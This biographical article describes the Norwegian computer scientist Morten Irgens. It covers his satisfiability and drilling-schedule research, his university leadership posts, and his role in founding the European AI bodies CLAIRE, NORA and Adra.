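# Morten Irgens: Norwegian computer scientist and organiser of European AI research

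## Who is Morten Irgens, and what did he do in computer science?

Morten Irgens is a Norwegian computer scientist and university leader. In 2018 he founded CLAIRE, a European confederation of AI laboratories now called CAIRNE, with the computer scientists Holger Hoos and Philipp Slusallek. He also co-founded NORA, a Norwegian network of universities and research institutes that work on AI. Earlier in his career, he worked mostly on methods of searching for values that satisfy a set of conditions, and on software that uses these methods to schedule oil drilling.

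Irgens took an M.Sc. in informatics at the University of Oslo (1986–1988) and a Ph.D. in computing science at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, Canada (1995–2001). The dates come from *Morten Irgens*, his staff page at Kristiania, a private higher education institution in Oslo. Aurora Universities' *Morten Irgens* describes the doctorate as being in artificial intelligence, which fits the subject of his thesis, *The Satisfiability Problem* (2001). In 2003 he founded Actenum, a scheduling-software company in Vancouver. From 2014 to 2019 he was research director and then vice-rector (deputy head) at what is now Oslo Metropolitan University (OsloMet), and he moved to Kristiania in 2019. The Org's *Morten Irgens* lists him as a vice dean at Copenhagen Business School from October 2023. A more recent copy of Kristiania's *Morten Irgens* lists him as a senior advisor in its Unit for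 Strategy and Governance.

Kristiania gives no employer for 1988 to 1995 or for 2001 to 2014. A business directory page, Zonebourse's *Morten Irgens*, lists positions that might fill these gaps: assistant professor at Portland State University in the United States, dean at Gjøvik University College in Norway, director at Precarn in Ottawa, and founder of a second Vancouver company, Girba Technologies. Zonebourse gives no dates for these positions, so it is unclear where he was working when he wrote most of the papers below.

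### Traffic control and over-constrained problems

The oldest paper in Kristiania's list is *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems: Towards the application to Road Traffic Control*, which Irgens and five co-authors contributed to an OECD workshop on expert systems in transport in Espoo, Finland, in June 1990. Its title suggests an early survey of possibilities. An expert system is a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists, such as an experienced traffic operator's rules for what to do when a queue at one junction backs up into the next.

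Irgens then wrote two more traffic papers, both with Christen Krogh and Hallvard Trætteberg. *A Novel Architecture For Traffic Control* (1992) appeared at a conference on vehicle navigation, and *Model based collaboration architectures for traffic control* (1997) was a book chapter. Judging by the titles, the focus had shifted from whether AI could help with traffic to how the parts of a control system should fit together. Irgens and Krogh kept writing together long after the traffic work ended, and published an essay on autonomous weapons in 2020.

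By the time of the 1997 chapter, Irgens was a doctoral student in Canada, and his later technical papers are in a different area. Knowledge4Innovation's *Morten Irgens* gives his background in AI as "Constraint Reasoning, and Modern Heuristics". Constraint reasoning starts from a list of variables, a set of permitted values for each, and conditions that rule out certain combinations. Suppose a company has one drilling rig and several wells to drill. The wells are the variables, the weeks of the year are the values, and one condition is that no two wells share a week. The program must find a week for every well without breaking any condition. A heuristic is a rule of thumb about what to try first, which can save a lot of time but isn't guaranteed to work.

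Sometimes no schedule can meet every condition, as when two wells both have to be drilled in the first week of March and there is still only one rig. Researchers call such a problem over-constrained. *Current Approaches for Solving Over-Constrained Problems*, which Irgens wrote with Pedro Meseguer (the first author) and three others, appeared in the journal *Constraints* in 2003. The usual approach is to allow some conditions to be broken. The program can look for the assignment that breaks the fewest, or it can attach a penalty to breaking each one and look for the lowest total. Commercial scheduling software needs something of this kind, since customers whose wishes conflict still want a schedule.

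### Choosing what to try first

Irgens's thesis was on satisfiability, the simplest form of constraint reasoning. The problem is to determine whether a set of variables, each either true or false, can be assigned values that satisfy every clause in a formula. Each clause lists a few alternatives, at least one of which must hold. A formula with *n* variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so trying them one by one is impractical when *n* is large.

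The classic method of avoiding that is the DPLL algorithm. Its name comes from Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland, who developed it in two papers of 1960 and 1962. It works as follows:

1. Choose a variable that has no value yet, and set it to true or false.
2. Propagate what follows. If a clause has only one alternative left, that alternative must hold, so set it. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania describe a "domino effect" here, because one forced value often forces the next.
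3. If a clause has run out of alternatives, there is a conflict. Backtrack: undo earlier choices until you reach one whose opposite value is still untried, and try that.
4. Stop when every clause holds. If both values of the very first choice have failed, no solution exists, and, as the *Handbook of Satisfiability* explains, the program can declare the formula unsatisfiable.

For example, the program might try to satisfy the formula (*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *c*) and (not *a* or not *c*) by first setting *a* to true. The first clause then holds, but the second requires *c* to be true and the third requires it to be false. Because of this conflict, the program has to go back and set *a* to false. The first clause then requires *b* to be true, and the whole formula holds.

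If the program instead begins with *c* = true, the third clause forces *a* to be false, and the first clause then forces *b* to be true. The second clause already holds because *c* is true, so the program solves the same problem with one choice and no backtracking. Changing the order makes little difference with three variables, but in a large formula a bad early choice can send the program through millions of dead ends before it returns to correct that choice.

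*On Selection Strategies for the DPLL Algorithm*, which Irgens presented with William Havens in 2004, is about the rule for making that choice. Havens, now an emeritus professor, worked on constraint programming at Simon Fraser University, where Irgens had studied. The university's page *Bill Havens* describes the field as an effective technology for scheduling, planning and configuration. The paper started from two beliefs behind the existing rules, that a program should search where solutions are more likely and that it should search where the remaining space is smallest.

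Both sound sensible, and the small formula shows why neither is enough. It has eight possible assignments, of which two are solutions: *a* false and *b* true, with *c* either way. Each possible opening move leaves four assignments, and they fare very differently:

| Opening move | What propagation does | Solutions among the four |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = true | forces *c*, then conflict | 0 |
| *a* = false | forces *b* true, leaves *c* free | 2 |
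| *b* = true | forces nothing | 2 |
| *b* = false | forces *a* and *c* true, then conflict | 0 |
| *c* = true | forces *a* false and *b* true | 1 |
| *c* = false | forces *a* false and *b* true | 1 |

A program that goes only by the likelihood of a solution has no reason to prefer *a* = false to *b* = true. Yet the latter settles nothing, and the next choice can still go wrong. A program that goes only by the size of what remains does no better, because *b* = false and *c* = true each fix all three variables at a stroke, and one of them runs straight into a conflict. (The counts in the last column are available only because the formula is tiny. A real solver has to estimate them, and cheaply.)

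Irgens and Havens gave evidence for both beliefs but argued that rules built on either were likely to yield modest results. They proposed a third approach, the utility strategy, and reported that heuristics of this kind performed better in experiments and that there was an optimal "utility balance". This suggests that a good rule balances the chance of success against the amount of search remaining, and that giving too much weight to either slows the search.

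It is less clear how far the result applies beyond plain DPLL. By 2004 the leading satisfiability solvers had added learning, in which the solver works out which choices caused a conflict and records a new clause to prevent the same combination from recurring. Learned clauses change how much each choice propagates, and the choice also affects which clauses the solver learns. A selection rule that wins in plain DPLL could therefore lose its advantage with learning. The reasons for wanting a balance would still apply, but the best balance might well be different.

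### Actenum and the drilling rigs

Actenum took constraint methods into the oil industry. Prometheus Group (2025), which later bought the company, and Zonebourse both say it was founded in 2003. Zonebourse names Irgens as the founder, but Knowledge4Innovation says only that he "participated in establishing" the company, so there may have been other founders. Zonebourse lists him as president, director and chief technical officer only from 2013 to 2014, which is odd if he founded the company ten years earlier. The 2013 may be a misprint for 2003.

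The company set out to solve the problem of which rig should drill which wells, and in what order. Rigs are expensive and oil companies rent few of them, so wells have to wait. *A Method to Optimize Onshore Drilling Rig Fleet Size and Schedule*, a paper from the Project Production Institute, puts the rent of a land rig at up to $22,000 a day and lists some of the constraints on the schedule. A rig's horsepower limits how deep it can drill. Rigs need maintenance and take time to move. Several wells may share one pad, a compact piece of ground, and drilling them together is cheaper than moving the rig away and bringing it back.

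In *Increasing Well Delivery Efficiency* (2019), Actenum calls scheduling two rigs and 25 wells "reasonably straightforward" and warns that the number of constraints increases exponentially as a schedule grows. Taken literally, this is doubtful, since the number of conditions between pairs of activities grows only with the square of the number of activities. The number of possible schedules grows much faster. Each schedule for two rigs and 25 wells can be represented as a line of the wells with a divider, where one rig drills everything before the divider and the other drills everything after it. These 26 objects can be arranged in 26 factorial ways, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Even in this simple case, no program can inspect every schedule. It has to work as DPLL does, by fixing something, working out what follows, and discarding whole families of schedules at once.

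In 2007, Irgens and William Lashar Lavenue published a paper on this problem, *Use of Advanced Optimization Techniques To Manage a Complex Drilling Schedule*, for the annual technical conference of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. It deals partly with how oil companies divide the work. A reservoir team, focused on production, decides which wells to drill and sets a time window for each. An operations team, focused on cost, then fits the rigs to those windows. If the windows are too tight, the plan goes back to the reservoir team. Planners often build in a lot of slack to avoid this, and the Project Production Institute's paper cites Irgens and Lavenue for the point that the resulting schedules may be far from the best available.

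That paper describes their method, the Rig Activity Scheduler. The program minimises the cost of moving rigs, subject to a target for production delay. It schedules the higher-performing wells as early as possible and gives each rig a roughly equal number of wells. It also adds a penalty for downtime, equal to the length of the downtime multiplied by the well's potential production rate. For example, a well that could produce 200 barrels a day and stands idle for ten days adds a penalty of 2,000 barrels.

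These aims can conflict, since the most productive well may be a long drive from the nearest free rig. The program compares them by applying a penalty for leaving a good well idle, much as one weighs conflicting wishes in an over-constrained problem. The Project Production Institute's paper therefore groups the scheduler with methods that combine the concerns of both teams, and classes several others as serving only one.

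The same paper doesn't say how much the Rig Activity Scheduler saved. It does give figures for its own, different method on a field of 237 wells in the northern United States, where production rates varied by 30% and costs by 19% depending on the number of rigs and the schedule. Rig scheduling can therefore make a large difference, but these figures don't measure how well Irgens and Lavenue's program performed. The paper also criticizes most methods in the field for assuming fixed durations for every task, when in practice drilling times and equipment availability vary.

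Actenum has conceded the practical side of this objection, writing that any schedule "will only be valid for a short period". On that view, much of the software's value lies in how quickly a planner can produce the next schedule. According to a trade article in Hart Energy, general project-management tools are a poor substitute because the scheduler has to arrange every sequence of activities by hand.

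At the petroleum engineers' 2008 conference, Irgens presented two more papers. *Optimization for Operational Decision Support: The Rig Fleet Management Case*, written with Ricardo Prieto Guzman, Jacqueline Stamatopoulos and Ken Jackson, moved from the single schedule to managing a whole fleet. Decision support software works out options and leaves the decision to the planner, and Actenum's main product is still called Decision Support and Optimization. Irgens wrote *The Impending Expertise Crisis: New Technology Comes to the Rescue* alone. The two papers are the last technical computing papers in Kristiania's list, and later entries deal with AI policy, language technology in Europe and running universities.

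According to Zonebourse, his role at Actenum ended in October 2014, the year he became research director in Oslo. By December 2025 Actenum had a different chief executive, Paul Maurer. That month Prometheus Group, an American maker of software for managing industrial equipment, bought the company for an undisclosed sum. Prometheus Group announced the purchase on 16 December, and *Actenum Corp. sold to Prometheus Group* (2025), a notice from Fasken, the law firm that advised Actenum, dates the sale to 15 December.

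## Which university posts has he held, and what did he set up in them?

Since 2014 Irgens has worked for three institutions, two in Oslo and one in Copenhagen. The dates up to 2022 come from the CV on Kristiania's staff page, and the Copenhagen date comes from The Org, an online staff directory. HiOA stands for Oslo and Akershus University College, which was renamed OsloMet in January 2018.

| Years | Institution | Post |
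|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | HiOA | Research director |
| 2015–2019 | HiOA, then OsloMet | Vice-rector for research and development |
| 2019–2022 | Kristiania | Chief development officer and dean |
| From 2022 | Kristiania | Chief development officer and vice-rector for research and artistic development |
| From October 2023 | Copenhagen Business School | Vice dean of innovation and impact |
| 2026 | Kristiania | Senior advisor |

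### Gjøvik and the cyber security centre

According to his biography on the site of Aurora Universities, a European university network, Irgens has been vice-rector three times and faculty dean twice. The table has only two vice-rectorships and one deanship. The missing deanship is probably the one at Gjøvik University College, which Zonebourse lists without dates.

It is less clear when and where he held the third vice-rectorship. He might have counted a renewed term as a separate one, but he held the post from 2015 to 2019, which is about one term, judging by the four-year terms OsloMet (2023) gave when it announced new vice-rectors. This suggests that he held the third before 2014, perhaps at Gjøvik again, though neither Zonebourse's list nor Kristiania's CV includes a vice-rectorship from that time.

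A post at Gjøvik would also explain his connection with the Center for Cyber and Information Security. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) runs the centre from Gjøvik and Trondheim, and describes it as a national centre for research, education, testing and training. Companies, public bodies and the military take part, and the centre has more than 80 partners in Norway and abroad.

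His biographies differ on his role in founding the centre. Aurora Universities calls him a co-founder (and calls the centre the "Center for Cyber and Information Technology", presumably by mistake). Knowledge4Innovation, in an older biography from his time as dean at Kristiania, says only that he "participated in establishing" it. The weaker claim is safer, because the writer of that biography used the stronger phrase "initiated and cofounded" for two other organisations in the same paragraph but not for the centre.

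### Research director and vice-rector in Oslo

The university colleges of Oslo and Akershus merged in 2011 to form HiOA, and the merger was still causing trouble when Irgens arrived in 2014. One department after another had moved from the Kjeller campus, outside Oslo, to the main campus at Pilestredet in the city. HiOA's director responded by setting up a committee on Kjeller's future, and Irgens, as research director, was one of the members from the central administration.

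In its report, HiOA's *Campus Kjeller/Lillestrøm* (2015), the committee said that students and staff at Kjeller felt forgotten and that HiOA had no clear strategy for the campus. The members discussed four ideas and dropped one, a national centre for teacher education, after staff in that faculty objected. They recommended making Kjeller an "arena for innovation", with a centre that would connect departments across faculties and sign long-term agreements with large employers in the region. The campus would also try out online teaching for the rest of HiOA. The arena would include two of the other ideas, a centre for lifelong learning and one where health and social work students would learn to work together.

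The committee wanted the research director to take charge of starting all this and to report on it to the vice-rector for research. That would have given Irgens a large new task, but he became vice-rector himself the same year. The members conceded that they had met only three times and hadn't worked the proposal out in detail. The report doesn't show which of the ideas were his.

As vice-rector he was responsible for research and development across the institution, under Curt Rice, a linguist who became rector in 2015. In 2023 OsloMet's rector thanked a later holder of the post, Per Martin Norheim-Martinsen, for making the research administration more professional and for leading the university's work on sustainability and innovation, which gives some idea of the job.

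Irgens also wrote a blog for staff. In a post on diversity from autumn 2015, he compared the share of women among professors and in senior academic positions generally at HiOA and Norway's universities, and found that HiOA had a much better gender balance than the rest. He admitted that the balance was much worse in its study programmes and in other kinds of job. He also argued that openness and tolerance are good in themselves and necessary for developing knowledge.

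The Org also lists a leadership role at OsloMet's Centre for Welfare and Labour Research. He can't have been its head, because Kåre Hagen has held that position since the centre opened in 2014. He may have sat on a board or steering group, but The Org gives no details.

### How HiOA became a university

For most of Irgens's time as vice-rector, HiOA was trying to become a university. Rice gave two reasons in *HiOA seeks university status*, an article in Oslo's student newspaper, Universitas. A Norwegian university can create study programmes at every level without seeking accreditation for each one, and he thought the word "college" was holding the institution back.

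The government stopped HiOA's first attempt to become a university. Torbjørn Røe Isaksen, the education minister, told the higher education newspaper Khrono (2015) that HiOA's case could not be decided under the old regulations. On 30 October 2015 the government gave the ministry power to reject such applications until it had set new quality criteria. Kristiania's list of Irgens's work includes a 2015 item with Rice and two others, called *HiOA: University på 97 dager* ("University in 97 days"), but HiOA took more than two years to become a university.

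Once the process resumed, NOKUT, the national agency for quality in education, assessed HiOA, which then applied to the ministry for the final decision. Universitas' *HiOA on track to gain university designation* gave August 2018 as the expected date and reported that HiOA had spent almost a million kroner on finding a new name, with Nova and Aker Universitet also on the shortlist. But the board decided just before Christmas to send the application, and according to Universitas' *From university college to full-fledged university*, HiOA became OsloMet on 12 January 2018. Nordic Labour Journal's *OsloMet's Rector Curt Rice wants to shake up academia* describes it as the third largest university in Norway.

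Rice was the public face of the campaign, and he credited his 2,000 employees. Irgens's own share can only be inferred. The rules required at least four doctoral programmes, and a vice-rector for research normally oversees doctoral training, so Irgens was probably involved in a good part of the case.

### SimulaMet and the other centres

The largest thing he helped to set up in Oslo was the Simula Metropolitan Center for Digital Engineering, or SimulaMet. OsloMet and Simula Research Laboratory, a Norwegian computing research institute, started it as a joint centre on 1 January 2018. Simula's *Congratulations to OsloMet* uses its earlier working name, Center for Digital Engineering.

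SimulaMet is a limited company owned 51% by Simula and 49% by OsloMet, but it does much of its work for the university. Its researchers teach and supervise OsloMet's master's and doctoral students. SimulaMet's *About* lists its main research areas as AI, communication systems and the management of information technology. The arrangement gave a new university a computing research group that it would otherwise have had to build one appointment at a time.

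Both biographies call Irgens a co-founder of SimulaMet, and Knowledge4Innovation's says he initiated it. SimulaMet's *Official opening of Simula Metropolitan* doesn't mention him. It describes the ceremony in January 2019, where Rice spoke for OsloMet and the centre's director, Olav Lysne, thanked "many people" on both sides without naming them. The claim therefore rests on the biographies, but it is believable because he was in charge of research at one of the centre's two owners when they founded it, and he later sat on its board. He is not on the current board.

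In April 2019, near the end of Irgens's term, OsloMet and SimulaMet opened a joint AI Lab. It was meant to coordinate research spread over many groups, and OsloMet's *A new artificial intelligence research centre* (2019) lists robotics, the internet of things and decision support in health care among the lab's subjects. According to OsloMet's *Artificial Intelligence Lab*, the university's Applied Artificial Intelligence research group started the lab. Neither of Irgens's biographies credits him with it, and his link to it is indirect, through SimulaMet.

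According to both biographies, he also had a part in setting up two more centres, though they state only that he was "involved in establishing" or "participated in establishing" them. HousingLab studies the economics of the Norwegian housing market. KAI is a competence centre for work inclusion, which means helping people who are shut out of working life to find and keep jobs. Neither subject is close to constraint reasoning or anything else he had published on.

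Aurora Universities writes that in his senior posts Irgens was "responsible for establishing or acquiring" research labs, centres and institutions. A vice-rector can do that in a field he knows little about, because his part is to find the money and partners and get the board to agree, while the researchers decide what to study. "Co-founder" in this sense means that he helped organise a lab, centre or institution, whether or not he contributed to its research.

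### Kristiania and the rules for becoming a university

In 2019 Irgens moved to Kristiania and took on two jobs at once. As dean he ran one part of the institution, the School of Economics, Innovation and Technology. As chief development officer he had a role covering the whole of it. He also kept a foot in his old workplace, as adviser to OsloMet's rector. In 2022 he gave up the deanship and became vice-rector for research and artistic development, while remaining chief development officer. (Artistic development is the counterpart of research for staff in the arts, who may produce a film or a design where others would write a paper.)

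Kristiania was a university college, as HiOA had been, and Irgens soon began writing about accreditation again, publishing three articles with his colleague Trine Johansen Meza. Two appeared in 2022, with titles that translate as "Politicians should not interfere in the award of the university title" and "Ten proposals for changes to the requirements for university accreditation". In the third, from 2023, they offered "two simple solutions" for reaching university status.

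HiOA's experience makes the argument about politicians easy to understand. NOKUT could judge whether a college did enough good research, but the government made the final decision, and in 2015 it had stopped HiOA's application before anyone looked at its merits. An institution that spends years building doctoral programmes to meet a set of rules has reason to want an expert body to apply those rules, and to want them kept the same. But a university can open study programmes without asking permission, so each new university changes what the state has to pay for and where students go, and voters might reasonably expect a minister to decide those things.

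Meza and Irgens's ten proposals are separate from Kristiania's official position, but both deal with the same rules. In its response to the government's expert group on accreditation, Kristiania (2023) discussed the number and type of doctoral programmes, the requirements on size and output, the need for predictability, and which decisions belong at which level. It ended with its own suggestions for change.

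Ola Borten Moe, the minister for research and higher education, had appointed that group. In September 2022 the group invited comments on what part politics should play in creating universities and what the criteria should be. Seven organisations, including Kristiania, answered, and the ministry published their replies in *Innspill fra institusjoner og organisasjoner til ekspertgruppen for akkreditering av universiteter* (2022).

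The group then recommended that institutions be able to become universities with fewer than four doctoral programmes. It also wanted joint degrees to count. Research Professional News' *Process hoped to help small institutions issue PhDs and simplify bureaucracy* reported that counting joint degrees would help small and rural institutions in particular. The government accepted much of this. By November 2023 it was proposing to require only one doctoral programme, provided it covered a significant part of the institution's activity, according to Times Higher Education's *Norway set to relax requirements for full university status* (2023).

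New rules took effect at the start of 2025. All universities accredited under the old rules, including OsloMet, have until 31 December 2026 to meet the current ones (NOKUT, 2025).

The law moved towards easier accreditation, which suited Kristiania. It is unclear whether Meza and Irgens had anything to do with it. The expert group wrote in its report, *Kvalitets- og akkrediterings-krav for norske universiteter*, that it had found all seven submissions interesting and useful, but that is a courtesy to seven organisations, and it concerns Kristiania's submission rather than the articles. The minister who appointed the group to look at whether the rules were out of date may well have been leaning towards change already.

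### Copenhagen, and where he works now

According to The Org, Irgens was on leave from OsloMet while at Copenhagen Business School (CBS). Aurora Universities also lists him as vice dean at CBS and as a member of the Danish universities' standing committee on innovation, which fits the job. His CV page at Kristiania still listed him as vice-rector from 2022 to "now" after the title at the top had changed to senior advisor, so it doesn't show when he stepped down.

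Irgens, whose title at CBS was vice dean, is easy to confuse with Morten Frederiksen, a sociologist from Roskilde University. CBS has announced Frederiksen's appointment as Dean of Research, Innovation and Societal Impact.

Kristiania listed Irgens as senior advisor in both July and September 2026. The Aurora Universities biography, which gives the Copenhagen post in the present tense, was still online in August. The two are compatible, because in that biography he also advises Kristiania's senior management while working at CBS. But biographies on partner sites often go unrevised for years, and Kristiania has updated its entry at least once since he became an advisor, moving him from the rector's office to the strategy unit. He is therefore best described in late 2026 as senior advisor at Kristiania. He may still hold the Copenhagen post as well, but the evidence for that is older and weaker.

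## How did he help to found CLAIRE, NORA and Adra?

Irgens helped to found the AI organisations CLAIRE and NORA in 2018, when he was vice-rector at OsloMet, and Adra in 2021, after he had moved to Kristiania. The evidence for his part in CLAIRE is much better than for his part in the other two.

### From research management to AI policy

By 2017 Irgens had not published a technical paper for nine years. That year he wrote a five-page essay, *Den nye teknologiske revolusjonen* ("The new technological revolution"), for Samtiden, a Norwegian journal of politics, literature and society. In 2018 he and three colleagues published *Kunstig intelligens er en stor mulighet for Norge* ("Artificial intelligence is a great opportunity for Norway"). Kristiania lists both as dissemination, meaning writing for people outside the field. Judging only by their titles, he seems to have moved from writing about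 technology in general to writing about AI and what Norway should do about it.

Irgens wrote the second article with Olav Lysne, who directed SimulaMet; Ole-Christoffer Granmo, who worked on AI at the University of Agder; and Jim Tørresen, who worked on robotics at the University of Oslo. If Lysne is counted under Simula, the four came from four of the seven institutions that founded NORA that autumn. Kristiania gives only the year of the article, so it may have come before NORA or followed from it.

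In June 2018, Irgens gave a reason for his interest in AI policy in DFKI's press release launching CLAIRE, *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*. China had announced a programme to dominate every area of AI by 2030. Irgens said he would have wished the Chinese well in any other field, because Europe has other strengths. But intelligent machines could bring dominance in "any imaginable area, from consumer goods to security", so he thought Europe could not ignore China's plan. He was arguing publicly for funding, and he may have had other reasons.

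### The call for CLAIRE

On 10 April 2018, 25 European countries pledged to spend more on AI research and to coordinate it better. On 25 April the European Commission followed with a preliminary AI strategy. The press release put the Commission's plans at about €20 billion, which made them sound larger than they were. A few months later, *Brexit, the AI race and other events* (Irgens and Krogh, 2019) gave more exact figures. The Commission was starting with €1.5 billion in 2019 and hoped that public and private investment together, most of it from others, would reach €20 billion a year.

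Machine-learning researchers had meanwhile published an open letter proposing ELLIS, a European laboratory for their field. CLAIRE acknowledges in its own history that this letter, the pledge and the Commission's strategy inspired it.

CLAIRE's own call came on 18 June, less than eight weeks after the strategy. In *A European Vision for AI*, Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek asked for a network of laboratories across Europe, some designated as centres of excellence, and a central hub partly modelled on CERN. They deliberately left the organisation and financing open. They wanted European research to be among the best in the world, to cover "all of AI and all of Europe", and to focus on AI that augments people's abilities instead of replacing them.

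CLAIRE differed from ELLIS mainly in its commitment to "all of AI". The proposal covered machine learning, but also search and optimisation, planning and scheduling, robotics and several other fields, including those Irgens had worked in. Luc De Raedt, a Belgian computer scientist who signed the letter, compared a narrow focus on deep learning to claiming that the invention of rubber tyres could lead to better engines. Deep learning has since gone much further in reasoning than that comparison suggests. "All of Europe" also mattered to Irgens as a Norwegian, because the proposed centres would be spread throughout the European Economic Area and EFTA. A plan limited to EU members would have excluded Norway.

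At this stage CLAIRE and ELLIS were allies. Hoos and colleagues said the ELLIS letter aligned well with their vision. *Toward a vibrant and exciting AI scene* (Riksen, 2018) reported that the two initiatives endorsed each other's proposals and coordinated their work. CLAIRE also brought ELLIS supporters into its advisory group on machine learning.

### Hoos, Slusallek and the first signatures

Holger Hoos was professor of machine learning at Leiden University in the Netherlands. He had moved there in 2016 after 20 years at the University of British Columbia in Canada. Irgens took his doctorate in British Columbia and founded Actenum in Vancouver, so the two may have met there, but CLAIRE's history doesn't cover how the founders met. Hoos did much of the work of explaining CLAIRE to the public. Dutch television news ran an item with him the day before the launch, and he told Riksen that Europe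 was losing young researchers to the United States, China and Canada.

Philipp Slusallek was a scientific director at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which calls itself the largest AI research centre in the world. He brought CLAIRE the institute's backing. DFKI published the launch press release and opened CLAIRE's German office on its premises in April 2019.

Irgens had less standing as a researcher than either of them, but he had run research at a large institution for four years and had just helped to set up SimulaMet. This experience suggests that he knew how to get separate institutions to commit to a joint body, though CLAIRE doesn't record who did what. According to its history, the three initiators did most of the early work themselves, as volunteers, with support from their home institutions.

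The evidence that he was a founder is nonetheless strong. His name is on the call, and DFKI, Riksen and CLAIRE all name the same three people as founders.

The best figure for the number of first signatories is 600. The launch release gives that number, from 20 countries, and CLAIRE (2023) repeated it in a statement five years later. Some later accounts give "over 550", and CLAIRE's *Press Releases* has 660 in the title of the launch release.

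The signatories included 102 fellows of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) and nine of its current or former presidents. The first 150 key supporters had an average h-index above 45. (A researcher has an h-index of 45 if 45 of their papers have each received at least 45 citations.) These figures are good evidence that established academics liked the idea, but weaker evidence of commitment, since signing a letter takes little effort. Some of the praise was also not independent. Wolfgang Wahlster, one of the leading supporters quoted in the release, headed Slusallek's institute.

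### From a list of names to an association

Support grew quickly at first. On 7 September 2018 more than 100 representatives of European AI met in Brussels. CLAIRE's *We Need to Take Bold Steps to Keep Europe Competitive* (2018) reports supporters from 29 countries. Shen covered the meeting for the South China Morning Post in *Over 2,000 European AI experts join hands to challenge US, China* and described a call for "Google-style" infrastructure. The later figures below come from CLAIRE (2019), DFKI and CLAIRE's website.

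| Date | Supporters |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2018 | 600 |
| 10 September 2018 | over 2,100 |
| 13 March 2019 | over 2,700 |
| 23 October 2020 | over 3,500 |
| Undated, probably 2021 | over 3,900 |

CLAIRE gained about 1,500 supporters in its first twelve weeks and about 1,400 in the next two years. In 2023 it described the 2,100 supporters it had in September 2018 as "AI experts", but at the time it had called them only "supporters". Anyone could sign, whereas CLAIRE elsewhere counts as experts only people with a doctorate in AI or the equivalent.

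The number of member laboratories is a better measure, since each laboratory has to decide to join. In a January 2019 article, Irgens and Krogh put it at 200 laboratories and institutions. They presented CLAIRE as a "massive effort" to make sure that Europe does what it takes in AI, but neither the article nor its author note mentioned that Irgens had co-founded CLAIRE.

At a symposium in Rome on 26 February 2019, CLAIRE announced a headquarters in The Hague and offices in Saarbrücken, Prague and Rome. Offices in Oslo, Brussels, Zürich and Paris followed. On 31 January 2020 the founders' movement became an international non-profit association under Belgian law. It promotes European AI, organises events, represents its members and takes part in EU research projects. The offices do administrative and support work, unlike the hub proposed in the 2018 call, which was to have a computer centre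 and robotics laboratories.

The Oslo office, hosted by NORA, opened officially in June 2021. According to CLAIRE, it covers Norway and the Nordic region, and its main event is NordicAIMeet, a symposium for doctoral students that CLAIRE and NORA run together. It also works with Norwegian institutions on applications for EU research funding. The office directly connected Irgens's Norwegian and European organisations, and he sat on the boards of both when it opened or soon afterwards.

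In September 2021, CLAIRE and ELLIS shared an innovation award at the German AI Prize, given by the newspaper Die Welt. Hoos accepted the award for CLAIRE as chair of the board.

About two years later, the association changed its acronym from CLAIRE to CAIRNE, pronounced "kern", but kept its full legal name. By its own account, it learned that "CLAIRE" was a trademark, faced a legal challenge after five years of undisputed use, and made the change on its lawyers' advice. CAIRNE gives no date, but the association still called itself CLAIRE on 26 June 2023, and five years after the launch would also be 2023. The change therefore probably came in the second half of that year or soon after.

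CAIRNE's size in 2026 is hard to establish because the counts found are old and inconsistent. CLAIRE's website gave over 400 research groups and institutions in 37 countries, with more than 24,000 employees. Another count, from about 2022, gave over 500 groups in 41 countries but only about 17,000 employees. The two counts probably used different methods, since more groups should mean more employees. The website also combines texts from different years. In one passage CLAIRE is legally incorporated, while in another on the same page it is "not yet a formally structured organisation".

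### NORA

NORA came a few months after CLAIRE and is a much more conventional agreement between institutions. Six universities (Agder, Bergen, Oslo, Tromsø, OsloMet and the Norwegian University of Life Sciences) and Simula Research Laboratory announced it in Khrono on 2 October 2018. NTNU was not among the founders, although CLAIRE lists NTNU's Norwegian Open AI Lab as a member of its research network.

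The partners wanted to strengthen Norwegian research and education in AI, machine learning and robotics. According to Simula's *NORA*, this meant developing joint research projects, exchanging students and researchers, encouraging start-ups and working more closely with business. NORA also took special responsibility for activities aimed at the EU's research programmes, Horizon 2020 and its successor, Horizon Europe, which made a connection with CLAIRE clearly useful. The partners also promised to improve understanding of AI's limits and its ethical and social effects.

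The first board had one member from each of the seven partners, and Irgens represented OsloMet. The University of Bergen's *New consortium to strengthen research and education in artificial intelligence* names the computer scientist Pinar Heggernes as its first chair. Granmo, one of Irgens's co-authors from that year, represented Agder. The University of Oslo hosted the secretariat.

Knowledge4Innovation's biography of Irgens goes further and says he "initiated and cofounded" NORA. His seat on the first board makes it easy to accept that he cofounded it, but whether he initiated it is harder to check. University of Oslo's *Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium (NORA)* (2018), a paper written that November for the science faculty's board, describes a joint initiative by the seven institutions and does not single out any person. Irgens may well have been the first to propose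 it, since he had just helped to launch a similar body in Europe. But NORA also needed the support of six other institutions, and the board elected Heggernes to lead it.

NORA had nine partners after a year, when they agreed on a common strategy that Simula's *NORA's 9 institutions have joined forces on AI with a new strategy* called unique in a Norwegian context. University of Bergen's *Partners* later put the number at fifteen. Around December 2025, NORA said it had seventeen members: eight universities, five university colleges and four research institutes.

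NORA has also gained some political standing. Sigrun Aasland, the minister for research and higher education, told its annual conference that the research community was central to Norway's AI policy, and that NORA had been "an obvious part" of a delegation abroad (Aasland, 2026, *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026*). The place in the delegation is a more concrete sign of influence than the praise, since ministers tend to be polite to their hosts.

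### Adra

Unlike CLAIRE and NORA, Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, exists to work with the European Commission. Five European organisations founded it in 2021: CLAIRE, ELLIS, EurAI, the robotics association euRobotics and the Big Data Value Association. CLAIRE announced that the Commission and the newly established Adra had signed a public-private partnership to invest €2.6 billion jointly.

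In a partnership of this kind, the Commission pays for research through Horizon Europe and the association's side undertakes to invest alongside it, so Adra did not have €2.6 billion to hand out. Adra's influence lies mostly in advising the Commission on which topics to fund. Membership gave CLAIRE a regular way to take part in that advice, whereas in 2018 it had relied on open letters.

In April 2022 Irgens and four colleagues described the arrangement to international readers in *Partnership on AI, Data, and Robotics*, a two-page article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. His co-authors were Edward Curry, Fredrik Heintz, Arnold Smeulders and Stefano Stramigioli. The names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't indicate who led the writing.

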